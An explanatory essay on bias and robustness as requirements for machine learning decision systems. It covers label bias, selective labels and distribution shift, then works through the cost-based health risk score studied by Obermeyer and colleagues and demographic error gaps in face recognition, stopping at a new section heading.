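# Bias and robustness as requirements for machine learning models that drive decision systems

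## What bias and robustness mean in a decision system, and why both are required

A machine learning model is a statistical rule that a computer fits to records of past cases and then applies to new ones. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, courts to estimate who will miss a hearing, and hospitals to estimate who is about to fall seriously ill. The model produces a number, a rule turns that number into an action, and people carry the action out. Together, the model, rule and people form a decision system. Institutions that rely on these systems face two requirements, low bias and robustness. Low bias usually means that the system does not put some groups of people at an unjustified disadvantage. Robustness means that it keeps working when conditions differ from those in the data behind it.

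Both requirements apply to the whole decision system. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that studying predictions alone overlooks what matters, because the final decision is what affects people. They cite a large pilot in which software suggested a suitable employment programme for each jobseeker, but caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions.

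### From past records to a decision

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay a loan. Failure to repay is the target. The bank cannot observe it in advance, so it chooses a quantity from its records to stand in for it, such as three missed payments within two years. This quantity is the label. For each past borrower, the bank then has facts from the day of the application, such as income and credit history (written X), and a label Y, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan.

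Training searches for a function r that turns the facts into a number as close as possible to the label, on average over the archive. Least squares, for example, picks the r that minimises the sum of (r(x) − y)² over all past borrowers. With unlimited data, the best choice would be r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of defaulters among people with exactly those facts. No real archive holds enough people with every combination of facts, so the algorithm has to fill the gaps using people with similar facts. For a new applicant, the function returns a score, say 0.12.

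The bank still needs a threshold, the score above which the system refuses a loan. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) explains that one half is the best threshold if both kinds of mistake cost the same. If a default costs the bank nine times as much as turning away a good customer, it should refuse anyone above 0.10, and the applicant at 0.12 gets no loan. Somebody at the bank has to choose that ratio of nine, because the data cannot supply it. The refusal then affects the next round of data, since a refused applicant leaves no repayment record. Barocas and colleagues therefore draw the whole process as a loop.

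All of this makes the average error small on people like the past borrowers. A small group has little effect on that average. Suppose one borrower in twenty belongs to a minority, and a change to the model would cut the minority's error by ten percentage points but raise everyone else's by one. The average error would rise by 0.45 points, so a procedure that minimises the average would reject the change. The small group also supplies fewer examples to learn from. Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that a group that makes up 5% of the population will likely get a less reliable model even if sampling is perfect and the group makes up exactly 5% of the data.

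A pattern that holds for the majority is sometimes wrong for the minority. Barocas and colleagues describe websites that tried to block fake accounts by looking for unusual names. A rare name is some evidence of a fake in a culture where most people share a small stock of names, but where most names are unique, a common name is the suspicious one, so a rule fitted to the first culture flags the wrong names in the second.

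Training gives even less assurance about how a model will perform in a changed setting, because it uses only data from the archive. Developers usually hold back part of the archive for testing, but the two parts resemble each other far more than either resembles the population the model will be used on. External validation, which tests the model on data from a place or time not used to build it, is a stricter check. It matters a lot in practice because, as Liu and colleagues note, many public bodies cannot build their own models and buy ones that vendors developed for some other population.

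### How bias gets in

Suresh and Guttag describe two imaginary colleagues. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks because her data had held too few of them. Her co-worker has a model that rates job candidates and rarely rates women as suitable. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and more ratings from the same assessors repeat the same fault. Distinguishing the ways in which bias enters matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

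A label can measure the wrong thing when it is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for another. Police forces use arrests as a proxy for crime, but arrests also depend on where officers patrol and whom they stop. As Mitchell, Potash and colleagues observe in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), lenders who use repayment to formal banks as a proxy for reliability understate the record of immigrant communities that borrowed and repaid informally. The cost of a patient's care is also used as a proxy for illness. Enough data will average out random noise in a proxy, but no amount will correct one that errs more for one group than for another. Barocas and colleagues regard a biased label as worse than a biased input because an error in the label is certain to reach the predictions.

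Past decisions can also enter the data as if they were correct. Essay-grading software learns from teachers' marks, and a hiring model may learn from managers' performance reviews. The labels are then people's judgements, including their prejudices, and the computer's output looks more objective than those judgements did.

Data can also leave out or underrepresent some groups of people. Boston once collected data on potholes through a smartphone app, so it learned most about the streets of people who owned smartphones. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, which researchers long used to train image recognition, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. In American healthcare, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), algorithms draw disproportionately on data from a few large hospitals in California, Massachusetts and New York.

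A subtler problem arises when an institution sees outcomes only for the people it selected. A bank learns who repaid among those it lent to, and a court learns who reoffended among those it released. Researchers call these selective labels. Mitchell and colleagues discuss two workarounds: extend the model to refused people as if they were like the accepted, or assume that the past refusals were all correct. They think neither assumption is likely to hold. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a constructed example in which training only on accepted people produces a model arbitrarily far from the right one, because the only outcomes observed are those that confirm the model. In medicine, when doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery, nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced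 Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) treats this as a selective-label problem with very high stakes.

The feedback loop can widen such gaps. In a study described by Barocas and colleagues, Lum and Isaac ran a published crime-prediction algorithm on Oakland police records. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents for drug policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates. When the simulation added the new arrests to the data for the next forecast, the difference grew.

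Deleting the protected attribute (race, sex or any other attribute the institution should not use) does not remove bias. A single visit to a website such as Pinterest is only weakly related to a person's sex, but a browsing history contains hundreds of such weak signals, and together they predict sex quite well. If a model relied on sex and the developer removes that column, the retrained model will use the same information from the remaining columns and compute nearly the same function. Many of these proxies are also relevant to the decision, so removing them discards useful information. For example, the age at which someone began to program is related to gender, but an employer can also use it to estimate the person's experience.

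Bias has two meanings here. The first is statistical: a systematic error, as opposed to random error that averages out. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the US standards institute NIST, starts from this definition but calls it too narrow. Delivery estimates that are always a few hours early are biased in this sense, but they don't wrong anyone in particular. The second meaning is unjust disadvantage, which can exist without any statistical error. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a perfect measurement of crime, which would produce statistically unbiased data that still reflected how a society defines crime. Better data can reduce systematic error, but data alone can't determine whether a difference between groups is unjust, because that is a moral question and, in some fields, a legal one.

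### Counting the errors

Every common error measure comes from one table that compares what the system did with what was true. For example, a hospital might have 1,000 patients, 200 of them with pneumonia, and a model that flags some of the 1,000 for treatment.

| | Has pneumonia | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

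- The base rate is the share of the group that truly has the condition: 200 of 1,000, or 20%.
- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags: 160 of 200, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition who are flagged: 80 of 800, or 10%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who truly have the condition: 160 of 240, or about 67%.
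- The false positive share counts the wrongly flagged against everyone in the group: 80 of 1,000, or 8%.

Mitchell and colleagues connect these measures with the points of view of different people. A healthy patient, or a defendant who would not reoffend, has reason to care about the false positive rate. A doctor who receives an alert knows only that the system flagged the patient, and so cares about precision. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise all of these measures across them.

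Two further measures apply to the score before anyone sets a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Barocas and colleagues put the typical deployed model's AUROC between 0.7 and 0.8. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed frequency. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients with a score of 0.3 turn out to be ill.

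### Robustness and the kinds of shift

A model is robust if its performance holds under distribution shift, which is any difference between the data it was trained on and the data it is used on. In security research, robustness also means resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered to cause an error. The joint probability of facts X and outcome Y can be factored in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y), and the kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes.

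- In covariate shift P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. The mix of inputs is new, but a given input still means what it did. A vision model that learned from daytime pictures and now runs at night is the example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).
- In base-rate shift, which many papers call label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. The outcome becomes rarer or more common, while cases and non-cases look as they always did.
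- In concept shift P(Y | X) itself changes. After a town's main factory announces its closure, ten years of steady work there no longer mark a safe borrower.

Concept shift is perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, according to *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), because it changes P(Y | X), which is what the model tries to estimate. It is also common in the tabular data that banks and agencies use. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to missing variables. When an unrecorded variable changes, the relationship between the recorded variables and the outcome can change too.

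Models can also rely on shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Barocas and colleagues mention an early medical model that associated asthma with a lower risk from pneumonia. The pattern was real, probably because patients with asthma were more likely to receive hospital care. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have denied them the care that kept their risk low.

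Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with distribution shifts that arise in practice, such as those between hospitals or countries. On every dataset, standard training gave substantially worse results on the shifted data, and existing methods for handling shift did not close the gap. However, they chose these datasets because performance dropped, and they also report shifts that had little effect, including one between locations in object recognition for driving. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that ordinary shifts can seriously reduce performance, but weak evidence about how often they do.

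Base-rate shift is the easiest kind to follow in numbers. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that it leaves a fixed model's sensitivity and false positive rate untouched. The reason is short. The model sees only X, and if cases and non-cases look the same as before, it flags the same share of each. Precision has no such protection. With sensitivity s, false positive rate f and base rate b,

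precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)).

If pneumonia in the hospital falls from 20% of patients to 2% and the model stays the same, 20 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The system flags 16 of them, as well as 98 of the 980 patients who do not have it.

| Measure | Base rate 20% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of patients flagged | 24% | 11.4% |
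| Precision | 67% | 14% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 89.8% |

The share of alerts that are correct falls from two in three to about one in seven. Restoring the old precision at the same sensitivity would require cutting the false positive rate from 10% to about 0.8%. The scores are also no longer calibrated, and a score of 50% that was accurate before the change now corresponds to a true risk of about 7.5%. AUROC stays the same and overall accuracy rises slightly, so a hospital that monitored only those two figures would not notice the problem.

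The hospital can partly solve this problem without new diagnoses, because it can always see what share of patients the system flags. Lipton and colleagues use that share to calculate b, the share of patients who have pneumonia. If the system flags 80% of patients with pneumonia, 10% of those without it, and 11.4% of all patients, then 11.4% = 80% × b + 10% × (1 − b), so b is 2%. The calculation assumes that pneumonia still looks the same on X-rays, so if the X-ray machine changed in the same month, the answer could be badly wrong.

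### Why both are requirements

A decision system needs fairness and robustness to do its job, though they are commonly treated as improvements to make after accuracy, if the budget allows. The hospital system above, for example, is not doing its job when six of every seven alerts are wrong, whatever its measured accuracy.

A faulty model can affect more people than a prejudiced loan officer because it treats every similar applicant the same way, not just those who reach one desk. If several lenders share the model, the applicant cannot escape by going elsewhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested this on standard fairness datasets and found that systems built from shared training data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) is more sceptical of the worry about a whole field using one algorithm. It notes that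 automation promises greater consistency, and argues that the stronger objection is the loss of information when everyone in a field decides by the same method. Even if that is right, an error in a shared model still affects everyone who uses it.

These failures are also hard to notice. A model returns a score for any input, including one unlike anything in the training data, and an ordinary-looking score gives no sign that the input was unusual. Evidence of a mistake also arrives late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the examples of fraud, which may be discovered only after an investigation or a disputed payment, and loan default, which takes months. When the bank wrongly refuses an applicant, it never receives evidence of the mistake.

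The affected person cannot easily correct the error either. An applicant can tell a loan officer that the credit file contains a mistake, but an online form may have no place to report it. Barocas and colleagues describe an automated assessment for home care that asked whether the person had any foot problems. The assessor answered no because the person was an amputee. When people cannot contest a score, the institution has to prevent such errors.

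People are also inconsistent and prejudiced, so a flawed model may still improve on the human judgement it replaces. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment, though they warn that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from the effect of wider reforms. Barocas and colleagues argue, however, that a model should be compared with an institution's procedures rather than one person's hunches, and institutions normally owe people reasons and a chance to appeal.

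A model's average error can hide both bias and a lack of robustness. A model with a 5% error rate overall may err on 3% of the majority and 43% of a minority that makes up one person in twenty. The 5% also describes only the data on which it was measured, so it does not show how often the model will err next year or in another town.

### A rare group as a shifted population

The same arithmetic links the two requirements. In a district where the minority makes up 30% of the population, that model's average error is 15%, three times the advertised figure, although neither the model nor either group has changed. The increase is the change in the minority's share (25 points) times the gap between the two error rates (40 points). *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) analyses this relation for any number of groups.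 It follows that if the error is equal in every group, a change in their shares of the population does not raise the average error, so equal performance across groups is a form of robustness.

A model is also, in effect, operating on a shifted population when it is applied to a member of a group that was rare in training, because it fitted its rule mostly to other people. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes differences between groups in the same terms as distribution shift. Two groups may differ in their inputs, in their base rates, or in what a given input means. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the last with HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose diabetes. Its levels differ in complex ways across ethnic groups, so a single model may not work well for any of them. Koh and colleagues measured the effect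 in a model that classifies land use from satellite images. Its training data included both the Americas and Africa, in unequal proportions, and its accuracy on later images was 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa.

A sound test of the claim that fairness always reduces accuracy has to first correct any mismatch between the mix of groups in the training data and the mix where the model will be used. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) considers a health model trained on data with 10% minority patients, for use in a region where they make up 30%. Ordinary training gives these patients too little weight for that region. A fairness rule may then appear to raise accuracy when it has only compensated for the wrong mix. Part of any measured trade-off, in either direction, may come from such a mismatch.

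A model that was fair when it was developed can also become unfair later. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a hospital that balanced its model's error rates across groups using 2019 data, after which disease rates changed by different amounts in different groups. By Lipton and colleagues' argument, sensitivity and false positive rates stay equal across groups as long as the disease still looks the same within each group, but precision does not. If two groups both started with a base rate of 20%, 67% of alerts were correct in each. If the base rate in one group then falls to 2%, only 14% of its alerts are correct, while the other group's figure stays at 67%.

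## A health risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments with primary care doctors. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use a risk score to help choose who gets a place. By industry estimates, commercial scores of this kind cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, tested one of the most widely used and found that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. Outside investigators of commercial software usually see only its outputs, but this team also had the inputs, the label and the patients' later health records, so they could trace the disparity to the choice of label.

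The product was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, according to GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019). Its inputs came from one year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medication and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. Primary care doctors received background information on patients above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them.

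### Comparing patients with the same score

The data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. All had insurance and were in primary care at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

If the score measures the need for care, patients with the same score should be about equally ill, whatever their race. If R is the score and H is health, the test is whether E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]. This test compares calibration across groups using the target (illness), whereas a routine check would use the label (cost). Obermeyer and colleagues measured illness mainly by counting each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict.

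At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score. The gap in HbA1c, the blood measure used for diabetes, was 0.6 percentage points, which the researchers calculate would imply a 30% difference in mortality.

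The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it who had more chronic conditions, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which no hospital knows in advance, so 46.5% is more useful as a measure of the gap than as a prediction of what a corrected model would achieve.

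Black patients were sicker on average than White patients, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, and should have made up more than the observed 17.7% of patients above the cut-off. An audit that compared only selection rates could have missed this. Black patients were 11.9% of the sample, so the score would have appeared to favour them.

### How a score can be calibrated for cost and biased for illness

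Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar health care costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

The score was biased because Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients. The difference averaged $1,801 per year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis.

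An example with invented figures shows how this affects selection. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition a white patient has and $1,600 on each one a Black patient has, and a model predicts spending perfectly.

1. The hospital admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000.
2. A white patient reaches that figure with four conditions, and a Black patient with five.
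3. Both then cost exactly $8,000, so the score is perfectly calibrated for cost in each group.
4. A Black patient with four conditions has a score of $6,400 and is not admitted, although a white patient with four conditions is.

If spending per condition in a group is k, a patient in that group with score R has R/k conditions. Two groups with different values of k therefore differ in illness at the same score, and predicting cost more accurately does not close that gap. Leaving out race does not help much either, because past spending and procedures already reflect the difference in care.

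Even insured patients can struggle to get care because they may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children for an appointment. Patients' relationships with their doctors also affect the care they receive. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. The patients assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

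### Training on a different label

Cost was an understandable choice because the programme existed partly to reduce spending, and insurance claims record spending well. The Society of Actuaries also judged ten widely used scores by how well they predicted cost. Convenience often affects the choice of label. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), an interview study of 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, found that they weighed validity against simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources required. Some replaced one candidate label with another when the first was too hard to predict.

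To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, excluding race. One predicted total cost, another the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of active chronic conditions. They trained on two thirds of the data and tested on the rest. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

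| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model best predicted the label it was trained on, but none trailed the best model by more than about 4.5 percentage points on any outcome. The Black share of the selected group nearly doubled from the first model to the last, and a developer who compared only accuracy would have had little reason to notice this difference.

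Doctors corrected little of the bias when they reviewed the scores. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, without changing the inputs or training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The result is good evidence that the label caused most of the measured gap, but weaker evidence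 about patient care, because the trial recalculated scores on existing data and did not follow patients through a programme. Some improvement was also likely because the new label included health and the test counted health conditions.

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth in October 2019, asking it to show that the score was not discriminatory or stop using it. GovTech reported the company's reply that the research had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The model did predict cost, but hospitals were using it to find people who needed care. The company also said the score was "just one of many data elements", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The researchers said they were working unpaid with the developer to put a better label into a later version, but neither they nor the company, in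 its published replies, said that hospitals received such a version.

### Keeping the label and changing the inputs

Another vendor tested its own cost-predicting scores and found no such gap. *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (Rode and Leida, 2020) compared 135,247 Black patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for those over 65, with an equal number of white patients of similar ages. Among those in the top 3% of scores from one model, white patients had 21.7 chronic conditions on average and Black patients had 21.5. Rode and Leida suggest this is partly due to leaving past costs out of the inputs and making little use of procedure codes.

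A reanalysis of the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues released supports that explanation. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost, one with all 150 available inputs and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic facts. The model with fewer inputs found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, whatever the size of the programme, and also selected more Black patients.

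It seems odd that a model would improve with less information. Let p be the cost predicted from some facts X, q the cost predicted when the developer adds one more fact, and H the patient's illness, expressed on the same scale. A theorem in the paper amounts to

E[(q − H)²] − E[(p − H)²] = E[Var(q | X)] − 2·E[Cov(q, H | X)].

The left side is the change in the predictions' error when they are used to measure illness. The first term on the right is the amount by which the additional fact moves the predictions, and it is never negative. The fact therefore reduces the error only if the predictions move with illness closely enough for the second term to outweigh the first. Of two patients with the same current illnesses, the one with higher past spending will probably cost more next year. If that patient is no sicker, adding past spending improves the prediction of cost but worsens the prediction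 of illness.

Removing inputs is therefore a possible remedy when no better label exists, but a developer who never observes the target has to assume how each input relates to it. Rode and Leida's result also calls for caution because they were testing their employer's product and counted chronic conditions from insurance claims. They acknowledge that their test could not detect unrecorded conditions.

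### Recorded illness also depends on access

A label based on chronic conditions has the same limitation, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded diagnoses as well as lower costs. In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) warn that a label of "no disease" may mean only that nobody tested the patient.

Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, measured how much is missing from the records. They used UK Biobank, a British research project that took blood from every participant at enrolment, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test. Among the 186,449 participants they studied, 19% of those with blood values in the diabetes range had no recorded diagnosis or treatment, as did 32% of those in the range for chronic kidney disease and 62% of those in the range for anaemia.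 One abnormal value is not a diagnosis, and some doctors may reasonably have decided that a borderline result did not warrant one. But even after a later abnormal result in primary care, only 37% of the kidney group and 38% of the anaemia group had a recorded diagnosis or treatment within a year.

The team then trained models to choose which people without a recorded diagnosis should have a blood test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with disease-range values than models trained on the blood results. Testing a model against later diagnoses could also be misleading. For anaemia, the team trained models with the same method on several different labels. The model with the highest AUROC for predicting future diagnoses had the lowest AUROC for identifying people whose blood values were already in the anaemia range.

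Missed diagnoses were not always more common among non-white or poorer participants. Over five years, doctors recorded a larger share of anaemia cases among non-white than white participants, by 14 percentage points, and a larger share in the most deprived fifth than in the least, by 11 points. But non-white participants waited somewhat longer for a diabetes diagnosis, after adjustment for other characteristics. These figures are British, so the direction of the errors may differ in an American hospital. If Black patients there were underdiagnosed more often than white patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded gap of 4.8 versus 3.8 conditions. Clinical measurements only partly avoid this problem, because doctors choose whom to test.

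The study covered a single hospital, but the developer's national analysis also found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the bias was not limited to that hospital. The size of the bias may well differ elsewhere, since it depends on how much less care Black patients receive for the same illness.

### Need is not the same as benefit

Even a perfect measure of illness would not show whom the programme helps most. A patient's benefit is the difference between their outcome with the programme, Y(1), and their outcome without it, Y(0), and nobody observes both. Hospitals avoid this problem by assuming that the sickest patients benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues point out this assumption but do not test it.

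*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) examined this assumption with data from five randomised trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained. Choosing people by their expected benefit did substantially better than choosing by risk when the researchers let the model see part of the outcomes in advance. With only the information a real programme would have, the data from most of the trials were not enough to estimate individual benefit accurately.

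None of these trials concerned care management, so they cannot settle whether sicker patients gain more from it, but they do make that assumption look uncertain. A clearer warning comes from an unemployment programme, where Liu and colleagues report that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. There can also be moral reasons to put need first even when someone else would benefit more, as they note, but a hospital that does so still has to measure need properly.

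### Finding a bad label before deployment

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem in a score that hospitals were already using. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a test called AEquity that developers can run before training the final model. They applied it to the same problem, using records of 1,024 patients, half Black and half white, and the same three candidate labels.

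For each label, the test separates high-risk from low-risk patients. It then trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses records and tries to reconstruct them, on each racial group. The test estimates how many records the network would need to learn the group's patterns from how quickly the reconstruction error falls with more training records. If a label selects similar patients from both groups, the two estimates should be close. For high-risk patients under the total-cost label, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 (0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale). Under the chronic-conditions label, the difference was not statistically significant.

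The test gives a useful early warning from a small sample, but it does not prove that a label is right. A label that was equally wrong for both groups could pass, and groups can differ for reasons unrelated to the label. Among low-risk patients, all three labels showed significant differences. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that when the test finds a distorted label, the developer may still need to collect a better one, which can be slow and expensive.

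*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives a reason to spend that money on labels before collecting more records. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues deliberately damaged the training data of seven standard datasets and tested the resulting models on undamaged data. In an income dataset, removing 80% of the women from the training data widened the gap in sensitivity between men and women from 8 to 9 percentage points, while relabelling 20% of the high-earning women as low earners widened it to 21. The effect was much smaller in some other datasets, especially where the remaining inputs revealed little about group membership.

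Ceccon and colleagues also propose measures to detect biased labels by comparing how well a model separates positive from negative cases in different groups. These measures would probably miss the bias in the cost label, because models predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) instead uses other measurements, such as blood pressure and HbA1c, to estimate the error in a recorded outcome. The paper tests this method by adding artificial reporting errors to data from real trials, so that the true error is known. In practice, the method depends on finding measurements that do not share the bias.

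Adebamowo and colleagues would have developers complete a review form before training begins. Developers would name the target, justify the label for every population in which they will use the model, and explain whether the label could reflect access to care or hospital routine. The same questions apply to a welfare office that uses past investigations as its label for fraud, and to a hospital choosing between definitions of sepsis. When measuring the target for everyone is too expensive, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring it in a smaller sample. Even if that sample is too small to train a model, it can show which of several models comes closest to the target.

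## Face recognition: unequal error rates and police searches

The health score had the wrong label, but developers of face recognition have much better labels because they usually know which photographs show the same person. Their systems still make more errors for some groups than others, partly because of who appears in the training photographs and partly because operators apply the same threshold to everybody.

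### From a face to a match

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on the tests he runs at the US standards institute NIST, sets out the steps:

1. Software finds the face in a photograph and aligns it.
2. A neural network turns the aligned face into a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to several hundred.
3. A second function compares two vectors and returns a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
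4. If the score reaches the threshold, the system declares a match. The system's owner sets the threshold.

The network trains on several photographs of each of many people. It learns to place vectors of the same person close together and vectors of different people far apart. If few of those people belong to some group, the network has few examples from which to learn to tell members of that group apart, and the vectors of different members can end up closer together.

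A small difference in the average similarity between different people's faces has a large effect on errors. Suppose similarity scores between different people in one group follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 is four standard deviations above the mean, and about one pair in 32,000 exceeds it. In a second group with a mean of 0.2 and the same standard deviation, the threshold is only three standard deviations above the mean, and about one pair in 740 exceeds it. The false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that count as a match, is 43 times higher in the second group. Raising that group's threshold to 0.6 would restore the first group's rate, but the system would have to work out which group each face belongs to and would miss more true matches in the second group.

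*FRTE Demographics*, NIST's running page of results, lists under-representation in training images as one possible cause of such displaced scores. These false matches occur even between excellent photographs. Missed matches depend much more on the camera. They are more likely when dark skin gets too little light or fair skin too much, or when nobody adjusts the camera for very tall or very short people.

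### Guessing sex and recognising a person

Public concern about these errors began with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which studied a different task. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify faces as male or female. Standard test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (about 80% in one and 86% in another), so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate among the three products was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Gender classifiers don't compare two faces, so these percentages don't measure how often a police system will mistake one woman for another.

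In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photographs from American government collections. In one analysis, it compared two sets of about 442,000 photographs each, making 195 billion comparisons with the same threshold throughout.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. Many algorithms did worst on African and East Asian faces, but some algorithms from Chinese developers reversed the pattern for East Asian faces. This supports the idea that training data explains the differences, but NIST did not have the developers' training sets and could not test it directly. In searches of a whole database, Black American women had more false positives, though not with every algorithm (infoDOCKET, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, 2019).

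### Have the gaps narrowed?

Face recognition has improved greatly overall. Grother's talk includes two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but two from 2024 and 2025 did so with very high confidence.

The ratios between groups' false match rates have not clearly narrowed. Grother reports that one algorithm, at a single threshold, falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland, 1 in 1,600 pairs born in Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana. The rate for Ghana was about 15 times the rate for Poland. When one man was from Poland and the other from Ghana, the rate was about 1 in a million, which is consistent with members of a group lying close to one another in the model's space.

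Comparing narrower groups gives larger gaps. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a vendor blog post, repeats a research result reported by the Federation of American Scientists. The best algorithm as of March 2025 produced 358 times as many false positives among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This figure compares two extremes among many groups, so it is not comparable with a difference between whole populations.

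Better accuracy helps even where the ratio stays the same. With a better algorithm, an operator can choose a stricter threshold, which reduces false matches in every group, and still find nearly everyone.

### Searching a million photographs

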